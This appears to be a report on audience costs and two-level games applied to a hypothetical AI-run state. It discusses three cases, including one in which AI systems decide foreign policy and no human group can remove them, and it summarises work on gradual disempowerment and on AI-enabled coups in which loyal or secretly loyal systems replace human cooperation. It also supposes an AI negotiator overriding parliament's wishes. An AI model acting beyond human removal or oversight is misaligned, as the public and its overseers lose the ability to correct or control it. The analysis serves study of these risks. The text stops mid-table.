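# Domestic audience costs, two-level games and the AI-run state

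## What domestic constraint means, and how an AI-run state might lack it

People at home watch how their leader deals with other governments, and some of them can punish the leader for it. Voters can turn a president out, legislators can refuse to ratify a treaty or pay for a war, and in a one-party state a committee of senior officials or a group of officers can remove the leader. The people who hold this power are the domestic audience, and domestic constraint is the effect of their power on what the leader threatens, signs or fights for abroad.

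Three bodies of theory deal with domestic constraint. Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games describes a negotiator who must reach a deal abroad and then get it accepted at home. James Fearon's theory of audience costs holds that a leader who would suffer at home for backing down can make threats that foreigners believe. The literature on the democratic peace offers explanations for why democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. All three describe human governments. If AI systems came to make a state's main foreign-policy decisions, and its public could no longer punish or replace anyone for them, something each theory assumes would be missing. No such state exists, so what follows about one is inference.

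Much work on war deliberately leaves out the domestic audience. It treats a state as a single actor with one set of preferences, so that "France" wants things and weighs risks much as a person might. This unitary-state assumption is a useful simplification because it lets a theorist ask what states would do under pressure from each other alone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked within the assumption and remarked that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate name for his subject. He also set aside the wars that happen because leaders enjoy the benefits of fighting while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thought this mechanism very important in practice. It cannot operate in a unitary state, because the actor that decides to fight also bears the costs.

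### Hidden resolve, and why words prove little

Fearon asks why rational leaders go to war when war destroys things both sides value, so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each, with an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, and any division that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both than fighting. The range of such divisions is $40 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs.

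One of his two main answers is that states cannot always bind themselves to keep a bargain once it suits them to break it. The other is private information. Leaders know their own resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than concede, but their rivals cannot observe it directly. In Fearon's model, state A seizes some share x of what is in dispute, and state B either accepts this or fights. If p is A's chance of winning a war and c is B's cost of fighting one, as a share of the prize, B will accept any x up to p + c. If A knew c, it would seize exactly p + c and there would be no war.

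A few invented numbers show what happens when A does not know. Keep the $100 prize and the even odds, let war cost A only $5, and let A think it equally likely that war would cost B $10 or $30. A can take $60, which either kind of opponent will tolerate. Or it can take $80, which the high-cost opponent will tolerate and the low-cost one will fight over. The bolder course is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = $62.50, so A chooses it and accepts an even chance of a war that a better-informed A would have avoided. (Had war cost A $20, the gamble would have been worth only $55, and A would have settled for the safe $60.)

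A cannot learn what B is willing to fight for just by asking, because each side gains by exaggerating. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not just ask London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. In the example, a B with costs of $10 would say so, but a B with costs of $30 would also claim $10, because if A believed it, A would take $60 instead of $80. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves more generally that if an announcement costs nothing to make, and A does not pick among its demands at random, then A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

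B lacks credibility here, which is how likely others think a speaker is to carry out a threat or promise. To gain it, B needs a costly signal, a statement or act that would harm an insincere sender too much to be worth imitating. Fearon lists five common ones. A state can arm itself, call up its forces, enter a formal alliance or keep soldiers abroad, or its leader can arrange to suffer politically at home if the announcement turns out to be untrue. None of these makes a crisis safe, and a signal often shows resolve because it carries a real risk of war that a less determined state would not want to run.

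Domestic audience costs differ from the other costs that make a state's signals credible because they require somebody at home who can punish the leader. Describing the limits of his model in 1995, Fearon said that these costs fall outside it because they presume an agent governing on behalf of a principal, "rather than a unitary state with a perfectly secure leadership". Perfectly secure leaders have to rely on their international reputation, expensive mobilisation or limited fighting. An AI-run state whose public could remove nobody would come close to being a real example of such a unitary state. It would have one fewer way of making itself believed, though it would keep the others, and scholars have long disputed how much the missing one is worth.

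### Three cases under one name

An AI-run state, in the sense used from here on, is one in which AI systems make the main foreign-policy decisions. Whether the public can still punish anyone for those decisions is a separate question, and loose talk of states "run by AI" tends to merge the two. At least three cases need keeping apart:

1. AI systems decide, but the public can still remove the government.
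2. Human rulers keep power, but AI workers, police and soldiers free them from needing the public.
3. AI systems decide, and no human group can remove them.

The division is the report's own; none of the authors discussed below draws it in these terms.

In case 1, a cabinet might hand crisis decisions to an AI system because the system is quicker or better informed, and still face an election the following spring. The domestic audience remains, but it is unclear whether voters would blame ministers for a decision no minister made, or whether the ministers' fear of losing office would affect the system's choices. The system has no office to lose, so ministers would have to write their own electoral risk into its instructions, or keep the power to overrule it and enough time to do so.

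In Case 2, humans still decide on war and peace, so it is not an AI-run state on the strict definition. It belongs here because it can remove most of the domestic audience, though probably not all of it. A ruler who no longer needs voters, taxpayers or conscripts may still need a dozen colleagues, and if they can depose him, they are a small domestic audience.

The domestic audience disappears altogether only in case 3, where no voter, general or party committee could punish the systems for bluffing. Other things might still limit what the systems did, such as their design, rival systems inside the same state, or foreign armies.

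Observers abroad could find it hard to tell the first case from the third, because elections might continue in both. This matters because a threat backed by a domestic audience works only if the rival believes the audience exists and can act.

### Why governments need their people

The fullest account of how a public could lose its ability to punish its government is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that people keep large institutions roughly in line with their wishes explicitly, by voting, complaining and boycotting, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. They suspect that the implicit kind of influence matters more and that it is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

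Governments depend on citizens for taxes, labour in the economy and the administration, and military service. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues treat this dependence as a main reason why states became more responsive to their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Dictatorships also depend on people, at least to staff the security services.

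Their closest real-world comparison for a government without this need is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and taxes its citizens lightly or not at all. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by the profits of AI firms could be in much the same position.

The second channel is force. A government must limit the harm it does to the population from which it draws its police and soldiers, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse an order. Automated police and armies would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance could let a state break up unrest before it builds. Automated weapons may also change how much the public minds a war. The third channel is law. If AI systems draft and interpret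 legislation, it may become too complex for citizens to contest without help from more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect elections to stop. In their milder scenario, politicians look to AI systems for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is, while voters still choose between politicians, but their choice matters less and less. Case 1 could move towards case 3 in this way without anyone abolishing anything. They expect governments to go along with it partly because AI administration is cheaper and more obedient than officials, and partly because a state that kept humans in charge of defence or diplomacy might fall behind its rivals. Rivalry between states, which domestic audiences are supposed to temper, would then push governments to do without those audiences.

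This argument is based on historical analogy, and the paper does not test it. The argument also assumes that AI will go on to replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique that takes Kulveit and colleagues as one of its two main targets, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such accounts.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the literature on why rulers shared power and assesses whether automation would remove their reasons. The need for soldiers looks like one of the stronger reasons. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, and the scholars he reviews explain this as a trade in which rulers got mass armies and soldiers got the vote, which was the most credible way to promise them a share of the proceeds later. Rulers also needed money for war, and citizens asked for the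 vote in return for higher taxes. Factory owners had some interest in public schooling because they needed educated workers, but von Knebel doubts how much this mattered, since the gains took decades to arrive and any single owner saw little of them.

He thinks automation weakens each of these reasons to a different degree. Drones reduce the need for conscripts, though he does not expect them to replace human forces entirely in the near term. Taxes may continue to give citizens some influence over wars. Skilled people remain a bottleneck in building AI, but that is a reason to educate a few people very well and gives everyone else little bargaining power.

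His review is less convincing on fear of revolt. He judges it an unlikely driving force behind modern democracy because democracy has little correlation across countries with a heavily armed citizenry. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to help bring Gaddafi down. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of what rulers fear from strikes and crowds. The review also quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who is said to have described the aim of his electoral reform as "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and it mostly leaves aside transitions that came about through revolution. If rulers gave up power because they needed soldiers, robot soldiers would remove that reason, but if they did so because they feared crowds, the effect of AI depends on whether machines can control crowds.

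Another gap in the argument is that the reasons rulers once had for granting the vote may not be what protects it now. Von Knebel partly acknowledges this by treating the rise of democracy and its survival as separate questions. Pensioners do not serve in the army and most of them no longer work, yet they keep their votes and governments court them. Parties, courts and habit may preserve a right well after the original bargain has ended, though nobody knows for how long. Von Knebel warns that modern democracy is so recent that there are few cases to study and many confounding factors.

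Power could also change hands quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that anyone seizing a state has needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep coming to work. They describe three ways AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy, and a small group could keep for itself the systems most capable at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Such a coup would bring about case 2 at once, even in an established democracy.

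The most serious objection is that force does not substitute for consent as easily as these arguments suppose. Commenters raised it in response to the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, which argues that firearms once made mass manpower decisive, and that robot soldiers and mass-produced smart weapons may now let a state be strong without being popular. One commenter replied that holding territory is harder than winning battles, and that no number of robots can secure a mine or a factory against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is prepared to kill or displace the people who live there. On this view, rulers would still need most of the population to accept them. The commenter estimated, without giving a source, that governments lose between 5 and 20 per cent of such struggles. Others answered that a state living off mines and automated factories needs far less cooperation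 than a modern economy does, and one participant said the disagreement was about how willing rulers would be to use mass violence.

The objection is a good one against the claim that public leverage would vanish, but it gives less reason to think the public would still constrain foreign policy. The ability to make a country ungovernable is hard to direct at a particular policy, and a ruler can buy off much of the danger with services and money, as von Knebel says of the Gulf monarchies, without conceding a vote on anything. Fearon's mechanism requires an audience that notices a particular broken threat and punishes a particular leader for it. A public that could only revolt might well stop its rulers from starving it without making their ultimatums to a neighbour believable.

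### Official roles for AI by late 2026

Albania is the clearest case of a government giving an AI system a formal post, though the post has nothing to do with foreign policy. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the state's online services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence" in a cabinet that parliament then ratified. He promised that it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* gives a more modest version, in which Diella would not handle procurement alone.

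A year later, little of this had happened. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), the head of Albania's procurement agency told investigative journalists that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. The state agency that built and runs it is under investigation over rigged tenders, though there is no sign that anyone used Diella to rig them. Elsewhere, AI that informs human leaders is the nearer prospect. In *Promise or Peril?*, McCauley (2026) expects AI to change how leaders prepare for war and make decisions about it.

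Albania is a very small version of case 1. Its voters can still remove Rama, and they know who appointed Diella. But the government never named a person legally responsible for what the system decides, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

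## Putnam's view: leaders bargain abroad and at home at once

Robert Putnam, a political scientist, built his theory around the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the main Western leaders met with Japan's prime minister. The world economy was still weak after the first oil shock, and the governments blamed each other. The Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more at home to help weaker economies grow. German and Japanese officials answered that careful governments should not have to bail out spendthrift ones, and the Germans complained about how much oil the Americans imported.

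*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) sets out the main promises in the package deal that ended the summit. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of West Germany's national output. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth in Japan. President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control by the end of 1980. The governments also made smaller promises on trade and inflation, and they carried out nearly all of the package.

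Each of these promises had powerful opponents inside the government that made it. In West Germany, the Finance Ministry, the central bank and Schmidt's coalition partners opposed a stimulus, while his own office, the Economics Ministry and the trade unions wanted one, partly with the 1980 election in mind. Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting foreigners push him into a policy he favoured. In Japan, the trade ministry and some business groups cited American pressure in arguing against the Finance Ministry. One Finance Ministry insider attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while a trade ministry official guessed that each accounted for half.

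American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil. Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but his political aides did not. Congress kept blocking the decontrol of oil prices, so in April 1979 Carter decided to lift the controls gradually by administrative action. Prices would reach world levels only after the next presidential election.

Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary for these changes but would not have been enough without a faction at home that already wanted them. He concedes that it is hard to know what would have happened without the summit. Bonn is also a single, unusually successful case, so it can show how domestic and international politics may become entangled but not how often they do.

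### Level I, Level II and the win-set

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide separately whether to accept it. Real negotiations are less orderly, because negotiators sound out opinion at home before they start and drop proposals they expect to fail there. The need for acceptance at home can therefore block an agreement that never comes to a vote.

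Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any decision at home that an agreement needs before it can take effect. The United States Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties is the obvious example. Ratification also fails when a debtor government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the unions refuse to cooperate. Ratification does not have to be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over whether Japan accepted a naval treaty signed in London.

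Constituents can only accept or reject what the negotiator brings back, since any change would reopen the talks abroad. They therefore compare the agreement with having no agreement, not with the one they would have liked best. The win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that constituents would accept. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators produced several tentative agreements that one government or the other rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

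### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on the constituents' preferences and coalitions, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' strategies.

The most important factor in constituents' preferences is how much they would lose if the talks failed. Those who would lose little can be choosy, which is why Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. The pattern of disagreement at home also matters. On some issues everyone wants more of the same thing and differs only over how much to risk for it. Hardly anybody complains, for example, that an arms treaty makes the other side scrap too many missiles. This kind of division sets hawks against doves and makes agreement harder.

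On other issues people at home want different things, and their division can give the negotiator more room. Suppose a government could bring back either of two agreements, P or Q, and needs a simple majority. If 45 per cent of its constituents would accept only P, 45 per cent only Q, and the remaining 10 per cent either one, then either agreement could pass with 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent would accept only P and the other 10 per cent either one, only P could pass.

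A deal abroad can also create a policy option that domestic bargaining alone could not. A majority may oppose higher oil prices, but some opponents might accept them in return for jobs in export industries. No domestic bargain can supply those jobs if they depend on faster growth in other countries. A leader who obtains that growth through an international agreement can win a majority for the higher prices. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage and considers it crucial to the Bonn deal.

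Institutions set how many people have to agree. Under the two-thirds rule, 34 of the 100 American senators can block a treaty. Strong party discipline widens a win-set because a leader can count on more votes. Anything that shields decision-makers from their constituents, such as central bank independence, also widens it.

Negotiators can also change a win-set through their tactics. A leader who rallies the public behind a demand shows foreigners that he means it, but the public may then refuse to accept a compromise. Diplomats like secrecy partly because publicity draws in groups who worry less about the talks failing. A leader who wants to widen his own win-set can offer side payments, which are benefits for particular people in exchange for their support. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama Canal Treaty ratified. In Putnam's view, the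 total value of a side payment to a country matters less than whether it reaches the people whose votes are in doubt. *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations* (Mayer, 1992) describes a European Community official who, to free trade in prunes, visited the French growers and arranged new payments equal to what they would lose to the Americans.

Side payments can be expensive. *Ratification Premium*, a study of American arms-control treaties, finds that Republican presidents had no trouble winning ratification, while Democratic ones had to make concessions to key endorsers. Carter nearly secured the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union by promising more defence spending, until a series of crises raised the endorsers' demands too high. Barack Obama won ratification of New START, a later treaty with Russia, by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear forces.

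### Promises a government cannot keep

Theories that treat the state as a single actor focus mostly on cheating, in which a government signs an agreement and later breaks it out of self-interest. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. Involuntary defection happens when the negotiator meant to keep the promise but cannot get it ratified or carried out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to go along.

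At Bonn the leaders seem to have feared this more than cheating. The agreement had no provisions for acting in stages or making one side's steps depend on the other's. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and could not take them back. A government that cheats whenever it can would have stopped there, yet hardly anyone in Carter's administration treated the pledge as irrelevant. His partners had worried about whether he could deliver, so the Americans had to convince them both that he could not promise much on energy and that he could deliver what he did promise. Carter sent a senior senator to Bonn before the summit and later explained his own political difficulties to Schmidt in private. He persuaded Schmidt that immediate decontrol was impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was possible.

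When one side doubts that the other can deliver an agreement, it will ask for more in return, because an agreement that may never take effect is worth less. Putnam adds that a negotiator has a reason to feign doubts about delivering in order to get a better offer. Thompson and a colleague studied why some investment treaties wait so long between signature and ratification. Their results generally supported the idea that domestic constraints, and governments' uneven ability to anticipate them, help explain the delay.

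Outsiders may struggle to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its parliament. The distinction is therefore less useful to a partner in practice, though a government that uses this excuse too often will find it harder to get anyone to sign an agreement with it.

### Tied hands and the 100 points

A small win-set makes agreement harder, but it can also get a negotiator better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed this out in 1960, and political scientists now call it the Schelling conjecture. If the other side can see that a negotiator cannot concede any more, it must accept his terms or get no deal. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, Italy's weak government pleaded that it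 might lose the coming election unless it got something, and the British negotiator recalled that this plea almost always worked.

An example shows both effects. Governments A and B have 100 points to divide, and each needs its legislature's approval. B's legislature will accept any deal that gives A 60 points or fewer. A's legislature at first requires at least 40 points for A, and this minimum then changes. Putnam does not say where in the range of acceptable deals the two sides will settle, so the last column assumes the midpoint.

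| Who must accept the deal in A | Lowest share for A | Deals both sides can accept | A's share at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| Tougher legislature | 55 | 55 to 60 | 57.5 |
| Tougher still | 65 | None | No deal |
| Government alone | 20 | 20 to 60 | 40 |

Raising the minimum from 40 to 55 cuts the range of possible deals from 20 points to 5, and every deal that remains is better for A than an even split. At 65, the legislature demands more than B can give, so no deal is possible.

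The last row removes A's legislature and leaves a government that would accept 20 points. The range of possible deals is now twice its original width, so the talks are less likely to fail. But if B offers 30, A's negotiator can no longer say that he would gladly accept but could never get the deal approved at home. Putnam likewise concludes that real governments can be weaker in negotiations abroad when they are stronger at home, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able than those from a democracy to claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal.

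This result depends on the government being easier to please than the legislature. Putnam points out that the chief negotiator has a veto too, so a deal has to satisfy both. If A's government would itself refuse anything under 40, and B knew it, A would not lose any points by abolishing the legislature.

It also depends on what B believes. Suppose B must make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and does not know whether A's legislature insists on 40 or on 55. Offering A 55 guarantees B 45, while offering 40 gives B 60 if the legislature accepts and nothing if it refuses. B does better to offer 55 if it thinks the chance that the legislature insists on 55 is more than one in four. A therefore has reason to exaggerate its legislature's demands, much as states in Fearon's model exaggerate their willingness to fight. A published voting rule or a hostile resolution in parliament is harder to fake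 than a negotiator's complaint.

B can do this too. If B's legislature lowered the most it would give A from 60 to 45 while A's minimum stayed at 40, a deal would still be possible and would favour B. If A's legislature also raised its minimum to 55, no deal would be possible, although either change alone would have left room for one. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, noted that earlier formal models of Schelling's idea had generally constrained only one side, and analysed a model that constrains both.

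### Does a constraint at home help in practice?

Evans, Jacobson and Putnam followed up the article with *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a collection of eleven case studies on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, judge that these studies offer hardly any general support for the simple claim that tied hands help negotiators.

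Hug and König then ran a more systematic test on the Amsterdam Treaty, which revised the rules of the European Union in the late 1990s. The negotiators started from a long draft of possible changes and removed items until all fifteen member states could accept what was left. For each state, Hug and König worked out which parties had to vote for the treaty under the ratification rules. They used opinion surveys to estimate what those parties wanted, and checked which items the negotiators removed. The governments dropped about half of the items to secure a smooth ratification, and states with tighter constraints at home were better at removing items they disliked.

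This is good evidence that ratification affects what negotiators agree to, but weaker evidence that a constrained government wins a larger share, because success at Amsterdam meant keeping an unwanted item out of the treaty. A state whose parliament prefers the status quo can block a change more easily than it can win a concession. Hug and König also had to treat every item as equally important to every government, since they had no data on which ones mattered most.

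Other evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. An article co-written by Meunier credits the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power its institutions give its negotiators. König, Daimer and Finke (2008) describe referendums as a powerful means of winning concessions in earlier treaty talks. Ten governments announced referendums during the negotiations over a constitution for the European Union. French and Dutch voters then rejected the text in 2005, and it never took effect. Announcing a referendum can therefore improve a government's terms, but it also creates a risk that voters will reject the treaty.

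Theorists have tried to work out when a domestic constraint helps a negotiator. Humphreys finds that a negotiator gains from unity at home on matters where the two negotiators agree, and from dissent at home where they disagree. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that a hawkish leader can renegotiate an agreement from a stronger position after an election, because a hawk's threat to walk away is believable. If voters choose candidates with this in mind, the advantage can lead hawks to reject pre-election deals that would have benefited both countries, and in extreme cases to accept worse deals than doves would.

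Mayer goes further and doubts that the size of a win-set matters in the way Putnam claims. A large range of possible deals can delay agreement because each side holds out for the end that favors it. A small range that both sides know about may produce a quick settlement because there is little to argue over. In the 100-point example, a legislature that insists on 55 leaves only five points to fight about. Mayer thinks Putnam should have paid more attention to where the possible deals lie, and this seems right. A gains from the higher minimum because it removes the deals that are worst for A. Removing the deals that are best for A would shrink the range just as much without helping A.

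The broadest complaint is that two-level games are a metaphor more than a theory. Putnam partly concedes this, writing that "Metaphors are not theories," but he takes comfort from a philosopher's remark that every science may have to begin with a metaphor. He also accepts that any testable version needs a theory of who holds power at home and what they want, but does not commit to one. Hug and König cite a formal analysis that tried every possible arrangement of preferences in a simple two-level game and concluded that "anything is possible". A domestic constraint helped in some arrangements and hurt in others.

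The complaint is fair when applied to Putnam's 1988 article, because if a constraint can help or hurt, pointing to one after the event explains very little. It applies less to work such as Hug and König's, which specifies the voters, the rules and the preferences before predicting the result. Researchers can use Putnam's vocabulary to decide what to measure, but their predictions come from the measurements.

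### Treaties with an AI-run state

None of this work concerns AI, so everything in this part is inference from Putnam's model. The inference depends on who, if anyone, is left at Level II.

If AI systems decide but voters can still remove the government (case 1), Putnam's model may need little change. Parliament could still reject treaties, and the state could still cite parliament's opposition when bargaining. But Putnam expects a human leader to put domestic politics first because his job often depends on it, so he has a reason not to sign what he cannot get ratified. An AI system would lack that reason unless ministers wrote it into its instructions, and it could sign agreements that parliament then rejects.

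An AI system with rigid objectives and control over the negotiations could also refuse agreements that parliament would have welcomed. In 1919, by Putnam's account, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and the main allies would have agreed to those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the treaty failed.

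If human rulers keep power but no longer need the public (case 2), Level II shrinks to the few colleagues or officers who could depose them. Involuntary defection should become rarer because fewer people can reject an agreement or obstruct it afterwards. For example, a union cannot wreck an austerity programme by withholding labour that machines now supply. However, the rulers would lose bargaining power. They might still claim that their generals would reject a concession, but foreigners would find that harder to check than a vote in the Senate.

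If AI systems decide and no human group can remove them (case 3), there may be no Level II. Rival systems inside the state might still have to agree with each other. If they did not, the state could carry out whatever it signed, barring technical failure or events outside its control, and its partners would know that any other breach was deliberate. The state might keep a parliament that voted on treaties, but once foreigners realised that parliament could not block a treaty, its objections would not get the state better terms. Like A without its legislature, the state would then have to accept low offers unless others believed that its AI systems would refuse them.

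Its partners would also lose the assurance that the people able to block an agreement have accepted it. Ratification gives them that assurance, and those people may object if the leader later abandons the agreement. Putnam thinks Carter's promise at Bonn had weight because breaking it would have done him serious political as well as diplomatic damage. In case 3 the government could enter or leave any treaty without asking anyone, so breaking a promise would do only diplomatic damage. Fearon's audience costs for threats would be missing for the same reason.

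Whether such a state would be a better or worse treaty partner depends on whether the other side worries more that it can't keep its promises or that it won't. The leaders at Bonn were mostly allies who expected to meet again, and they worried about whether promises could get past domestic opponents. Such partners might find an AI-run state easier to deal with. A rival that mainly fears being cheated would gain little from knowing that the state could keep its word. It would also have no faction inside the state to win over, as the Americans had in Germany and Japan, and no wavering legislators to persuade with side payments. The rival would have good reason to demand the protections that the Bonn agreement left out, with each side acting in small steps and only after the other had done its part.

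## Fearon's view: fear of punishment at home makes threats credible

In Putnam's model, people at home help a negotiator by refusing to accept certain deals. In James Fearon's theory of threats of war, they help by being ready to punish their leader. A leader who threatens war in public and then backs down may look weak or incompetent, and may lose office. Fearon calls this penalty an audience cost. Leaders who would face this penalty bluff less, so foreigners have more reason to believe their threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) set out this theory a year before Fearon's article on the causes of war, which put domestic politics aside.

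### The 1994 model

Fearon treats a crisis as a war of attrition, in which two states want the same prize and each hopes the other will give up first. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. In the model, escalating means only holding out in public a little longer. The crisis ends when one of them attacks or backs down.

Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the payoffs. If either side attacks before the other has backed down, there is a war, and each side bears its own cost of fighting, w, net of anything it might win. If one side backs down first, the other gets the prize, worth v, and the leader who backed down bears an audience cost of c × t, where t is how long the crisis has lasted and c is how fast that leader's audience cost grows. Özyurt suggests that this cost might grow because the longer a leader stands firm, the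 more people he persuades that he means it, and the more he loses by backing down.

Suppose first that each side knows the other's costs. War would cost each side 6. Audience costs grow by 1 a day in state A and by 0.5 a day in state B. After day 6, A's leader would lose more by backing down than by fighting, so he will never back down. B's leader does not reach that point until day 12. If the crisis reached day 6, B would have to give in, so it does better to give in on the first day, before its leader has built up any audience costs. A wins without a fight, and neither leader incurs an audience cost.

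In Fearon's model, however, each leader knows how much war would harm his own side but has only a rough idea of how much it would harm the other. Some leaders expect little harm from war and plan never to back down. Others would eventually back down, but hold out for a while in case the rival does so first.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, audience costs are the same as before, and each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6.25. These numbers are invented but satisfy the conditions in Özyurt's restatement. A wavering leader in A adds 1 to his audience cost each day he waits. If B gives up on day t, the leader gains the prize and escapes the audience cost he has run up, worth 10 + t in total. Waiting and quitting are therefore equally good for him when B's chance of giving up is 1/(10 + t) a day. In equilibrium, B's chance must equal this, because otherwise A's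 waverers would all quit at once or all keep waiting. By the same reasoning, A's chance of giving up is 0.5/(10 + 0.5t) a day.

At this rate, the share of A's possible leaders who are still holding out after t days is 10/(10 + 0.5t). The point of no return comes when all those still holding out would rather fight than back down and incur the audience cost. This happens on day 5, when the share still holding out equals the share of A's possible leaders for whom war costs less than t, which is t/6.25. Both shares are then 80 per cent. By that day, B's leader would incur an audience cost of 2.5 for backing down, and war would cost him less than that in only 40 per cent of cases.

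So 20 per cent of A's possible leaders and 60 per cent of B's would back down by day 5 if the other side held out that long. Most of B's retreats happen at the very start. At the daily rate above, only a third of the leaders who hold out past the first moment give up over the next five days, so 40 per cent of B's leaders must give in immediately to reach the 60 per cent total. The crisis ends as soon as either side gives in, so A actually backs down in about 10 per cent of crises and B in about 58 per cent. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent, neither side ever backs down and there is a war. The risk that two accountable leaders will trap each other is a problem for any claim that audiences bring peace.

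### Who backs down, and why power drops out

Fearon's main result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. The crisis also reveals how willing each side is to fight, which words alone could not do. At the start, B knows only that A's cost of war is between 0 and 6.25. If A is still holding out on day 5, B knows that the figure is below 5, and A knows that B's is below 2.5. Each can infer this because a less determined leader would have backed down earlier, before the punishment at home for retreating grew so large.

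More surprisingly, in Fearon's 1994 model, publicly observable differences in strength and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, a companion article by Fearon, uses a similar model to challenge the conventional wisdom that military threats work better when the balance of power or interests favours the state making them. The example shows how strength can have no direct effect during a crisis. The cost of war affects how many leaders give in at the start, but not the daily chances of giving up after that. A weak state that picks a quarrel with a strong one and does not give in immediately is probably unusually determined, so its weakness is by then a poor guide to what it will do next.

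Fearon took it as a working hypothesis, not a result of his model, that democratic leaders can create audience costs more easily than dictators, since voters can remove a leader at less risk to themselves than plotters can. If so, democracies should signal their intentions more credibly and clearly, and two democracies in a crisis should need fewer steps to understand each other. Fearon thought this might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's precautions frighten the other. But any leader with an effective audience has this advantage, and a country may be called a democracy without having such an audience.

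In Fearon's model, a leader always gains from being more exposed to punishment at home. Özyurt found that this depends on how one models resolve. He kept the rest of the game but assumed that some leaders will never back down, whatever the cost of war, perhaps because they believe people at home would never accept a retreat. The side whose audience costs grow faster then has the advantage only if v/w is greater than z/(1 − z), where v is the value of the prize, w is the cost of war and z is the chance that a leader is of this type. If the prize is worth 2 and war costs 5, v/w is 0.4, so faster-growing audience costs become a handicap once z passes 2/7, about 29 per cent.

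The handicap arises because a leader whose audience costs are rising quickly has more to lose by waiting. He will hold out only if his rival seems likely to give up soon. In equilibrium, less determined rivals therefore give up quickly, and any rival who remains after a few days looks stubborn. An audience cost that is high from the first day, but grows no faster than the rival's, is always an advantage in Özyurt's model. He offers his result as a possible reason why leaders often avoid clear threats. He illustrates it with Britain, which threatened Iran only mildly in the Abadan crisis of 1951 but gave Argentina serious warnings in 1982. Two cases picked to illustrate a model cannot test it, but his result weakens the claim that more accountability always means more bargaining power.

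### One threat, three audience costs

Audience costs can make a threat work in two ways, which are easier to tell apart in a smaller game with a single threat. A target holds a prize worth 10. A challenger can threaten war to get it, and the target can concede or resist. If the target resists, the challenger can fight or back down, and if it backs down it suffers an audience cost of *a*. Thirty per cent of challengers are resolved, meaning they would rather fight than have nothing, and the target cannot tell which ones.

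| Outcome | Challenger gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 10 |
| Threat, target concedes | 10 | 0 |
| Threat, target resists, challenger backs down | −a | 10 |
| Threat, target resists, war | 2 if resolved, −4 if not | −5 |

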